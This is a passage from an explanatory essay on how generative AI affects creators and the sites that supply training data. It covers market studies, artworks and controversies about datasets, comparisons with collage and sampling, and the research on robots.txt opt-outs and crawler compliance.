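A smaller effect appeared across a wider population on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists after the NovelAI image generator came out in October 2022. Comics need characters to look the same in every panel, which the generator did badly. A month later, AI accounted for 22% of new illustration posts and only 4% of comics. Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to paid subscriptions or other commercial pages cut theirs by 14.3%. Each illustration also attracted fewer bookmarks. The decline was steeper for artists who mainly drew characters that AI users favoured, which suggests that competition contributed to it, not only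 anger about training. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists took up AI.

Two research teams reached different findings about books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 mostly self-published novels sold on Amazon and matched the novels to daily sales. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20% of titles and earned 11.3% of revenue. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Eight AI-heavy titles under one pen name earned $1.7 million before Amazon's cut.

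The researchers stress that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Some of that gap is expected, because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it accumulates older titles, which usually sell less than new ones. A better test compares revenue per book from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text it fell in seven, so weak sales of AI books can't be the whole explanation. The exception was fantasy and horror, the last genre AI reached, where these books earned 35% more.

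That pattern fits the theory that a flood of AI books lowers what human authors earn, but it doesn't prove it. Genres differ in other ways, and revenue had risen in 2024 before it fell. The detector, Pangram, also missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 experiment, so some books in the "no AI" group may contain AI text.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) are more optimistic in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Monthly book releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 books contained detectable AI text. Most of these AI books found few readers, but the researchers estimate that they raised the value readers got from new releases by about 7% in 2025. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since, and their output without AI has stayed stable, according to the newest version of the paper.

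Both can be right, because an author may publish as many books as before and earn less from each. The teams' figures for AI's share also differ because Chakrabarty and Liu's team left out books that had hardly ever sold, and these include much of the AI output.

### The sites that supply the data

All of these artists and authors faced new competitors, so their behaviour can't show how people react to training itself. A natural experiment on Unsplash, a site for free stock photographs, comes closer. In August 2020, before image generators were a threat, Unsplash released a set of 25,000 nature pictures for uses that included training commercial AI. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose pictures were in the set with those whose pictures were not.

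Affected photographers were more likely to leave, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the set cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when capable image generators became widely known. Where the researchers could check, the same photographers hadn't slowed down on Instagram, so they were withdrawing from Unsplash rather than giving up photography. Peukert and colleagues calculate that releasing the entire catalogue would have halved the supply of new pictures.

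Unsplash photographers had already agreed to a licence that lets anyone use their work commercially without paying, so legal permission didn't prevent the damage. Paying them, or asking them specifically about AI, might have prevented it.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were of little help. Stack Overflow had been shrinking since the mid-2010s, when people posted around 200,000 questions a month, but by the end of 2025 they were posting only a few thousand. Peukert and colleagues cite one study that found the quality of answers had fallen and another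 that found contributions had improved, perhaps because people now take the easy questions to a chatbot.

The site licensed its archive to Google and OpenAI in 2024, but the decline continued. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question, however much the chatbot's owner paid for the archive. The chat helps only that programmer, and thousands of later readers may miss out on a public answer they could have used.

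Wikipedia has held up better. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views over the preceding months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It had just reclassified a wave of visits, many apparently from Brazil, as traffic from bots built to look like people. The foundation blames AI answers in search engines and chatbots, along with young people's preference for video, but an annual comparison can't separate these causes. It worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer editors and donors. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024), an early study of twelve language editions, found little evidence that ChatGPT had affected the number of edits or editors.

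The cost of serving crawlers is easier to measure. Wikimedia said in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for downloads of pictures and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular articles, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near readers. Crawlers that collect everything also request obscure pages, which cost more to serve because they have to come from the central servers.

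Museums and libraries have fewer engineers to deal with this. In June 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, a project on open access to cultural collections, published a survey of 43 institutions called *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. Some learned of the problem only when their websites stopped working. Institutions having trouble with bots were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

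The comparison with mining is unusually close here, because a crawler that overloads a museum's website keeps people out, even though copying may not use up the knowledge itself. Copyright has little to do with this problem, since anyone may copy an out-of-copyright painting and Wikipedia's licence allows reuse with credit. Slower crawling and a fee for heavy use would both help. Wikimedia already sells companies a fast feed of its articles and offers bulk copies for free.

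### Whether culture becomes more uniform

Critics also fear that AI will make culture more uniform. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a chatbot. Readers rated the assisted stories as more novel and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But many writers got similar suggestions, and the assisted stories resembled one another more.

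AI suggestions can make writing more uniform by moving it towards one culture's style. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave people in India and the United States an AI autocomplete tool to use while writing about subjects such as food and festivals. The Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. If one of them typed "S" to begin the name of the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan, the tool might offer Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson.

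These are short tasks with a single tool, and the evidence from markets is less clear. On the stock-image site, AI-generated pictures introduced subjects and styles that the agency had lacked, then clustered closely around them, while artists working without AI moved into niches. Illustrators on Pixiv who faced the most AI competition started drawing a wider range of characters. Competition from AI can evidently push individual artists to vary their work more.

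Chakrabarty and Liu's team looked for borrowed language in bestselling novels by searching for phrases of five or more words that occur in at most five other books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6% of the text in AI-heavy bestsellers, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with no detected AI text, and 19.1% in prize-winning or shortlisted fiction. The gap between the two kinds of human writing is about four times as large as the gap between human and AI bestsellers, so popular genre fiction was repetitive well before writers used AI.

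A longer-term fear is that human artists will stop sharing new work and models will learn mostly from other models. In *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024) support this fear with figures from art sites where established artists' uploads fell while newcomers' rose. But they defined established artists as those who had posted before January 2022. Any such group shrinks over time as people lose interest, while the number of newcomers starts at zero and can only increase. The Unsplash study is better evidence. It found that the affected photographers' new pictures were about 30% less novel than other people's.

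### What licences would change

MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, a summary of Goldberg and Lam's work, argues that stronger copyright protection would pay artists and also reduce crowding, by making AI images more expensive to produce. How much it would reduce crowding depends on the price of a licence. At Freepik's prices, licensing everything in LAION-5B would cost at most $234 million. If customers generated ten billion pictures, that would add about 2.3 cents to each, which is too little to make an art director commission a human artist instead.

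Much higher fees would have more effect, and so would mass refusal if it left developers without enough good material. Models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of out-of-copyright and openly licensed text, give some evidence of how much worse models would then be. They performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama at a similar size. A permission rule might therefore have delayed today's chatbots by a few years, but it probably wouldn't have prevented them. The delay would have helped people who needed time to change jobs.

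Licence fees would also not reach many of the people who have lost the most work. A freelancer who writes product descriptions usually signs the rights over to the client. If an AI company paid for those descriptions, the money would go to the client that replaced her with a chatbot.

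## Artworks and essays made about training data

Artists were exhibiting training datasets before image generators threatened their commissions. In September 2019, Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen opened *Training Humans* at the Fondazione Prada's gallery in Milan, a show of the photographs that researchers had used to teach computers to recognise people. They published a long essay to accompany it, along with a website where visitors could see how a model trained on ImageNet would label them.

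### The names ImageNet gave people

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen divide a dataset into a taxonomy, the classes within it, and the individual labelled pictures, and argue that every layer contains political choices. ImageNet's taxonomy placed an old word for intersex people under "sensualist". Its classes treated all nouns as equally visible, although a debt can't be seen the way an apple can. Among the individual pictures, a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", and a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser".

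Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, and deny that better data would solve the problem. IBM had tried to make face recognition fairer with a dataset of nearly a million Flickr photographs, sorted by measurements that included the shape of the skull. They argue that a more varied dataset mostly makes surveillance work on more people.

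The argument is convincing for "debtor" and "snob" but less useful as a claim about all labels. If "apple" is political too, calling a label political doesn't help anyone decide whether to remove it. ImageNet's own makers found a way to decide which labels to remove. Yang and colleagues asked online workers to rate 2,394 of the dataset's categories for people, on a scale of 1 to 5, by how easily each word brings a picture to mind. The median was 2.36, and only 219 categories scored above 4. By this test, most of the categories should never have been in an image dataset, including inoffensive ones.

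The website ImageNet Roulette let people see how ImageNet's labels would be applied to them. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, software detected any faces and passed each one to a neural network that the artists had trained only on ImageNet's categories for people. The site then returned the photograph with a box around each face and a label. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that the site labelled an editor at The Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while it gave people of colour racist slurs. One Black user said it gave him only words for his race, whatever picture he uploaded.

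The labels that *ImageNet Roulette* gave to faces depended on the artists' choices as well as on the training set, although Paglen writes that the project lets the training set "speak for itself". A network of this kind has to pick a label from its list for any face it receives, and most researchers never trained on that list. The part of ImageNet they used for their annual competition had only three categories of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The work therefore showed what somebody could build from the full dataset, not what ordinary image recognition was doing. It showed this very effectively, because an insult is harder to ignore when it is attached to one's own face than when it appears in a spreadsheet.

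Five days after the exhibition opened, ImageNet's makers announced that they would remove 600,040 pictures, about half of those in the categories for people. The Art Newspaper credited the artwork in its headline. Crawford and Paglen said ImageNet Roulette had achieved its aims and took it offline on 27 September. It is doubtful that the artwork alone caused the removal, because Yang and colleagues had begun their review in September 2018, blocked downloads of these pictures in January 2019 and submitted a paper in August. In their announcement, they don't mention the artwork and stress that the work was solely theirs. The publicity may have affected the timing of the announcement, and it certainly affected how many people heard about the removal.

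By March 2021, according to ImageNet (2021), its team had removed 2,702 of the 2,832 categories for people and made a version of the competition pictures with blurred faces. These changes dealt with most of the labels and some of the privacy problem, but the team had still not asked the photographers for permission. Crawford and Paglen also saw a drawback to deleting such datasets, because companies had already trained systems on them, and outsiders can't check what those systems learned from once the pictures are gone.

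### The women on the gallery wall

The exhibition included more than a hundred photographs from JAFFE, a dataset of facial expressions posed by ten Japanese women. Michael Lyons, one of the researchers who made it, learned of this several weeks after the opening, when a Netflix producer asked him for permission to film the pictures. The women had taken the photographs themselves at Kyushu University in 1996, pressing a remote shutter while watching their reflections. They had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, the only use the dataset's terms allowed.

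In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) accuses Crawford and Paglen of doing what they criticised. Visitors paid to enter the exhibition, and the bookshop sold a catalogue containing the faces. In January 2020 the artists showed the faces again at Maxim's, a Paris restaurant, during an event for the fashion brand Prada. Visitors' photographs of the exhibits then spread across social media. Getty Images offered one for sale that recognisably showed a JAFFE volunteer, by then a university dean, who Lyons says was shocked.

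The Fondazione Prada told Lyons that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. That is hard to believe, given that the event featured a Michelin-starred chef. Crawford had said in an interview that anyone who recognised a face, including their own, could have it removed. Lyons replies that consent must be obtained beforehand. The offer was also of little use to women who had no reason to know that their pictures were on display in Milan.

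Paglen's reply was angrier. Lyons (2021) recounts in *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* that Paglen accused him on Twitter of harassment and of trying to shut down criticism of training data, and called him a phrenologist. Lyons says neither artist had ever addressed his concerns about consent.

Lyons is right about consent, though Crawford and Paglen could have defended themselves better by pointing out that the public can't judge datasets it never sees and that critics often need to reproduce what they criticise. Even so, the faces didn't have to be recognisable. Crawford and Paglen had covered the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their own essay, and Lyons masked the women's faces when he reproduced photographs of the exhibition.

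Lyons also disputes the essay's claim that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he explains that he and his colleagues made it to compare a mathematical model of vision with human judgement. Sixty Japanese women rated every picture for six expressions, and the documentation warns that no expression is purely one emotion. The journal *AI & Society*, which had reprinted the essay, eventually sided with him on both points. Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) records that the editor removed a figure because of copyright and consent concerns, along with the sentence about JAFFE's purpose, which is still in the online essay.

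Even so, JAFFE did become a training dataset. Other researchers adopted it as a standard test for software that classifies expressions, and Lyons co-authored the first study to train a neural network on it. His results also support the essay's broader theme that labels for faces are unstable. Observers saw more surprise and disgust than fear in the pictures of the women posing fear, and 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans recognised one woman's angry face as angry. Crawford and Paglen could have cited these findings.

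### Following the faces

Adam Harvey, an artist who studies surveillance, worked with the technologist Jules LaPlace to find out who was using face datasets. They searched for research papers that cited a dataset, checked that each had used it, and mapped the researchers' institutions. In *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, Harvey (2021) applies this method to a Microsoft collection of about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web. Microsoft called them celebrities, but they included 798 journalists. Microsoft also published a list of another 900,000 names, including Paglen's, and encouraged researchers to collect those people's pictures themselves.

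Microsoft said the dataset was for non-commercial research. Harvey found that its users included IBM, Hitachi, Huawei and SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company, as well as researchers at a Chinese military university. After the *Financial Times* reported on his findings in 2019, Microsoft took the website down. Copies remained on GitHub, and by 10 June people had downloaded another copy 44 times from a file-sharing site. That November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the dataset.

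Duke University withdrew a dataset of camera footage of its students after the same investigation. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) quotes an apology from the researcher responsible and reports that 143 of the dataset's verified citations, or 47.8%, came from China. In January 2021 Harvey launched a search tool. According to KIM, a research group in Karlsruhe, it let people check whether face datasets contained photographs from their Flickr accounts.

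Harvey's investigation showed where the pictures go after a dataset's release, a question the ImageNet dispute had left open. He also avoided the mistake made in Milan by shrinking the faces in his published mosaics until they were no longer identifiable. But he could do this work only because academics name their datasets in published papers.

### Steyerl's "Mean Images" and a map of five centuries

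The German artist Hito Steyerl was also on Microsoft's list of names. In her 2023 essay "Mean Images", she describes asking Stable Diffusion for a picture of herself and getting an unflattering face. She plays on several senses of "mean", as the picture is an average, is unkind, and raises the question of what such a picture can signify. A photograph records light from something in front of a camera, whereas a generated portrait shows what is statistically likely, given a dataset's pictures and the words attached to them. Steyerl compares this to the work of Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, who superimposed portraits of convicts in the hope of finding a criminal type. She adds that low-paid workers do much of the sorting that makes the averages possible.

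Steyerl's pun on "mean" has some basis in the mathematics. Training favours the estimate of the noise with the smallest squared error, which is the average of all the possibilities. At the first step, when the picture is all noise, that estimate implies a blur of everything that fits the prompt. But each later step narrows the possibilities, and the random starting noise helps to determine which picture emerges. The result has sharp eyelashes, which Galton's composite photographs never have. A generated face is therefore one sample from a distribution rather than its mean, although most samples resemble what was common in the training data. Steyerl's account describes the tendency towards the typical better than it describes how any single picture is made.

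Crawford made *Calculating Empires* (2023) with Vladan Joler, who had drawn the Nooscope with Pasquinelli. The diagram is about 24 metres long and traces technology and power since 1500, with one half on communication and computation and the other on classification and control. Visitors can follow today's datasets back to censuses, police photographs and colonial archives. It won a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. The work makes a good case that states have long classified people without asking them. But a diagram that places older records such as a census beside a present-day dataset such as ImageNet can't establish how much, if at all, they influenced it.

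### Making a dataset by hand

The British artist Anna Ridler makes her own datasets instead of criticising existing ones. In 2018 she spent three months in the Netherlands photographing ten thousand tulips, and stopped when the season ended. In *Myriad (Tulips)*, Ridler describes buying, carrying and stripping the flowers, then writing labels under the photographs by hand. She had to decide whether a petal was white or pale pink, and whether a bud had begun to open. The photographs fill more than 50 square metres of wall, and she used them to train the model for a later work, *Mosaic Virus*. By her count, ImageNet has only about 1,000 tulips among its 14 million pictures.

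She also chose the size of the dataset for artistic reasons. A model trained on too few pictures repeats one or two of them, while one trained on too many loses the oddities she wants. In Right Click Save's *An Interview with Anna Ridler*, she says that the labour and the choice of what to include have "always been the subject, not the method". Ridler has given 600 of the prints to the V&A in London.

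Anna Ridler's *Myriad* makes the work behind a dataset visible and shows that one person can train a model without using anyone else's pictures. This is feasible because the model only has to produce tulips. At her rate of ten thousand photographs in three months, a dataset the size of LAION-5B would take about 146,000 years.

For her latest series, *Every Iris* (2025–26), Ridler copies captions containing the word "iris" from the LAION-5B dataset in pencil, on sheets as large as those of old scientific atlases. She sorts the captions into flowers, eyes and people, with about 2,000 in each piece. The title of one piece gives the proportion that mention Van Gogh, 9.54%. Many of the flowers were his paintings printed on coffee cups, shower curtains and umbrellas, so a model trained on the dataset may have learned his work partly from pictures of merchandise.

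### Choirs that negotiated

The musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who helped create the Have I Been Trained search tool, asked people to make training data together. For *The Call*, which opened at London's Serpentine gallery in autumn 2024, they wrote a songbook and recorded 15 community choirs around the UK singing it. Researchers from IRCAM, a French music institute, and engineers from Stability AI helped train models on the recordings.

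*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) explains how the singers were to control the dataset. A company belonging to the Serpentine acts as a "trusted data intermediary", an organisation that holds data on behalf of the people who made it. Performers have legal rights over recordings of their performances, and an agreement pools those rights so the intermediary can license the dataset on terms the singers accept. The terms cover who may use the recordings, for what, and with what credit and payment. Soloists, whose voices might identify them, can also ask the intermediary to exercise their rights under data protection law.

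A data steward held online meetings with the singers and then surveyed them. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people using the recordings to train one. While 92% wanted credit for their choir, only 34% wanted it for themselves. Some found the word "data" dehumanising when applied to singing. These answers suggest that many people care about who will use their work and why, which a single yes or no to AI training doesn't record.

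There is less evidence on licences. Only 37 people answered an anonymous poll about them, and most favoured sharing the recordings for non-commercial use, with credit and under the same terms. Ding and colleagues ran the project they describe, and the gallery that commissioned the artwork also controls the intermediary, which could be awkward if the gallery's interests ever differed from the singers'. The arrangement also depends on knowing every contributor from the start. It would have suited the illustrator if someone had invited her to paint herons for a dataset, but it can't be applied to a picture a crawler has already collected.

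Herndon and Dryhurst's next project, *Starmirror*, relies on people giving material away. At Berlin's KW Institute in the winter of 2025–26, visitors sang with choirs to create a public dataset of voices, and Kunstsammlung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *K21 Starmirror Training Performance* announces further sessions in Düsseldorf until October 2026. The Berlin show included Public Diffusion, an image generator trained only on public-domain pictures. KW Institute for Contemporary Art's *Starmirror* (2025) says that the model's dataset has 40 million pictures and that the model needs at least 600 examples to learn a general concept. An app commissioned by the Okayama Art Summit in Japan asks people to photograph what the dataset is missing.

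The artists blame the platform economy more than AI. A public model addresses the complaint about private ownership, but the public domain doesn't guarantee consent, since it includes colonial photographs of people who had no choice about being photographed.

In India, artists have adapted commercial image models. *Beyond Bias*, a project by the company Gooey.AI and the Goethe-Institut that began in March 2025, brought together more than 200 people in nine workshops. When prompted for a Mughal miniature, a type of detailed court painting, ordinary generators produced symmetrical palaces and decorative clothes without the crowded storytelling of the originals. Participants collected their own pictures and used them to fine-tune one commercial model, Flux, by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) shows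 one result, a miniature of women riding a bicycle, and describes others of women protesting in New Delhi.

Prasad and colleagues, who organised the project, give examples of improvement but no measurements of it. They report that participants' main reservation was the project's dependence on a company's model trained on undisclosed data. The artists could correct how the model handled miniatures, but they had no say over its training data. At a workshop in London, participants could at least decide whether their own datasets would be available for training future models.

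### The comparison with collage and sampling

Other artists see no need to start again with clean data, arguing that art has always been made from other art. The filmmaker Kirby Ferguson has long made this case in his series *Everything Is a Remix* and has extended it to AI. Hannah Höch cut up Berlin magazines for her collages around 1920 without asking the photographers, and hip-hop producers built records from other people's drum breaks. A strict rule about permission would have stopped both, and hurt people with little money and no lawyers most. These artists consider it inconsistent to accept such works in museums but call an artist who trains a model a thief.

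Artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 also made the comparison with collage, calling Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a collage contains pieces of its sources and most generated pictures contain none. That helps the defence, since a typical output copies less than a Hannah Höch collage does. But generated pictures also lack much of what people value in collage, because viewers can't recognise the sources, such as an illustrator's heron behind a generated one. Someone looking at a Höch collage can recognise a politician's head on a dancer's body and get the joke, and a listener can trace a musical sample to the record it came from.

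The history of sampling is also a less helpful precedent for AI companies than it sounds, because successful musicians who sample pay to do so. After a US court ruled against the rapper Biz Markie in 1991, record labels began to insist on licences, and commercial sampling now normally requires permission. Albums built from dozens of samples became too expensive to make, which was a real artistic loss.

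Sampling wasn't always fair before that either. Producers have used a few seconds of drumming from the Winstons' 1969 song "Amen, Brother" on thousands of records. Gregory Coleman, the drummer, died in 2006 without receiving royalties for it. In 2015 fans raised £24,000 for the band's leader, Richard Spencer. Critics of extraction would recognise the pattern, so a resemblance to sampling doesn't show that training is fair.

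The comparison is most convincing for an artist who picks an archive, trains a small model on it and is open about the source. She selects her material, as a collagist does, and the result may comment on it. A company that trains on billions of pictures selects very few of them by eye, and it sells a tool rather than an artwork. This makes it more like a publisher of sample libraries, the collections of ready-made sounds that producers buy. These publishers usually pay musicians to record the sounds or license existing recordings.

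Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst use the word "spawning" for making music with AI models trained on recordings, because they think "sampling" no longer fits. Sampling reuses a piece of a recording, whereas a model trained on a singer's voice can generate performances of songs she never sang. Herndon released Holly+, a model of her own voice, for others to use. She could decide to do this because she knew whose voice the model was trained on.

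## Opt-outs, protective software and collective refusal

Holly Herndon could set the terms for a model of her own voice, but most creators have no such control. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli et al., 2025) reports interviews with 20 professionals about what they want from companies that train on their work. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven worked mainly in software. They were asked about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners call the "3 Cs". Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property, and people in the creative industries later used it against AI.

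All 20 wanted payment, and almost all wanted companies to ask first, but they disagreed about credit. Some thought their names were too obscure to matter, and some employees thought the credit belonged to their employer. Others didn't want their names attached to whatever strangers might generate. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made pictures with a model trained on his work.

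As with the choir singers, consent depended on the circumstances. One programmer was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they threatened his job. Employees said they could hardly refuse their own company. Several people minded less about work done for a client or employer than about personal projects, which no contract covers.

Payment would not resolve some artists' objections to AI training. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024. Only one made most of her living from art. Many made art as gifts or for fan communities, and one compared training to "tracing", the practice of copying another fan's drawing without asking, which is taboo in those communities. Some refused to use AI out of solidarity with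 other artists. One had stopped posting art online and now showed it only in person, which protects the work but loses the artist an audience. The people who volunteered were mostly critical of AI, so the interviews explain why some artists refuse it but can't show how many do.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

The usual way to refuse is through robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers. To block OpenAI's training crawler from her whole site, an illustrator would write two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". The first names the crawler, and the slash covers every page. She would need similar lines for Common Crawl's CCBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and any others she knew of. The convention dates from 1994, when it was mainly meant to stop crawlers from overloading servers, and it works only if the crawler's owner chooses to obey it.

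An artist may not know about robots.txt or be able to edit it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of the file. It also examined 1,182 websites listed by two American artists' organisations. More than three-quarters of these sites used one of eight hosting services, and of those services only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt freely. Squarespace offered a switch for blocking AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists it hosted had turned it on. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, gave artists no control over the file.

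Registries are meant to solve this by letting people object to the use of a picture wherever it is hosted. In 2022 Spawning, a company that Herndon and Dryhurst co-founded, opened Have I Been Trained, where artists could search LAION-5B and mark pictures they wanted left out of training. Stability AI agreed to respect the list for Stable Diffusion 3. By spring 2023 the list covered about 80 million pictures, or about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Most had been entered in bulk through platforms such as Shutterstock. Artists who used the search tool had to find each copy of a picture, and the list had no effect on developers who never consulted it.

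Newer signals let a site allow some uses and refuse others. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for millions of sites, introduced one in 2025 that can permit search engines while refusing AI training with "ai-train=no". Few sites adopted an older "noai" tag from the art site DeviantArt. Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has been trying to agree on one vocabulary for such preferences. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* gives August 2026 as the target date for a proposed standard, but that month's draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), carries a warning that its contents do not reflect a consensus. According to notes from the IETF group, an earlier final round of comments also ended without agreement, and the group does not plan any technical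 enforcement.

### How much of the web has opted out

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the first large measurement of opt-outs, caused some alarm. It used archived robots.txt files to trace the crawling rules on 14,000 domains that had supplied text to three popular training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler linked to AI. By April 2024 the figure was 5–7%, and among the largest sources it had risen from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. These figures include sites that blocked only one company. Among the largest sources for the C4 dataset, sites blocking OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, while those blocking Meta held 4.1%.

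Later studies have counted different things. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) applied the rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of web pages rated as educational. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most-visited websites. *State of Web Access 2026* (Zyte, 2026) comes from a company that sells web-scraping services. The widest survey, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), crawled more than 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

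| Study | Date of the rules | What it measured | Share opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens in three web datasets | 5–7% |
| Fan and colleagues | January 2025 | Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | 8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | Top million sites that block GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Zyte | 2026 | Popular sites that block AI crawlers by name | 12.7% |
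| Lawenda | October 2026 | Sites in five countries | 0.70–3.82% |

Popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as ordinary ones in Lawenda's five countries, so the low figures in the last row don't mean that people have changed their minds. Zyte says that nearly four in ten sites "effectively block" AI crawlers, but most of those have a rule against all bots. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of popular sites completely banned all bots in 2024, so Zyte may be counting partial bans.

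News sites block AI crawlers more often than any other kind of site, and the more reliable outlets are the most likely to do so. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with under 4% of those rated low. If developers respect these blocks, their models may train on a worse selection of journalism, which would harm readers as well as the companies.

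In Lawenda's survey, 78% of Czech opt-outs came from the default settings of hosting companies and shop platforms, nearly all from one platform, Shoptet. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet seems to have added "ai-train=no" to its shops' files in a single update. Merchants can change the setting, but around 60% of the shops carry the line. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. By contrast, only 0.19% of the Squarespace sites in the survey had switched on the platform's AI block. The much higher rate among American artists on Squarespace suggests that artists care far more about opting out than most site owners do.

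Blocking AI crawlers by default can protect people who have never heard of robots.txt, but it weakens the claim that an opt-out expresses the creator's decision. Leaving a site open by default has the same problem, since an owner who never changed the setting hasn't agreed to training either.

### Crawlers that ignore the file, and copies it can't reach

Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own sites and found that most of the big companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance's did not. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tracked 130 self-identified bots on a university's websites for 40 days and found that they complied less as the rules became stricter. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

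More recent figures are higher, but they mostly concern bots other than training crawlers. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. Digiday reports that the rate had reached 30% by the fourth quarter. These totals include chatbots that fetch pages to answer users' questions. PPC Land (2026) reports a rate of roughly 15% for such page fetchers in Europe in the first half of 2026, a count that excludes training crawlers. TollBit sells licences and bot controls to publishers, so it benefits when they worry about bots bypassing robots.txt. The evidence that major companies' named training crawlers ignore refusals is weaker than the headlines suggest, though none of these studies can identify a crawler that successfully poses as a person.

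A site can also block crawlers at the network level, as Cloudflare does for its customers. This works even on crawlers that ignore requests to stay away, but only if they are recognised, and Liu and colleagues found that Cloudflare's list of crawlers was incomplete. A site also couldn't block Google from collecting its pages for AI training without disappearing from Google's search results, because Google uses the same crawler for both.

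Even if a crawler obeys every opt-out, the copies it made earlier remain, such as the news articles in Common Crawl's archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites now block Common Crawl from crawling.

Opt-outs also miss copies on other websites. Fan and colleagues removed every opted-out site from FineWeb-Edu, including *The New York Times*, then searched the rest for long passages that also appeared on the newspaper's site. The share of documents with a match fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three-quarters of the matches survived, many of them in republished articles. The same applies to any copy of the heron painting that an admirer pins on Pinterest.

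An opt-out also cannot change a model that has already been trained. As early as 2022, Ghosh and Fossas, in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, asked developers to get consent before adding art to datasets and to provide ways to "unlearn" works whose owners withdrew it. The sure way to remove a work's influence is to retrain the model without it, which no company will do for a single work.

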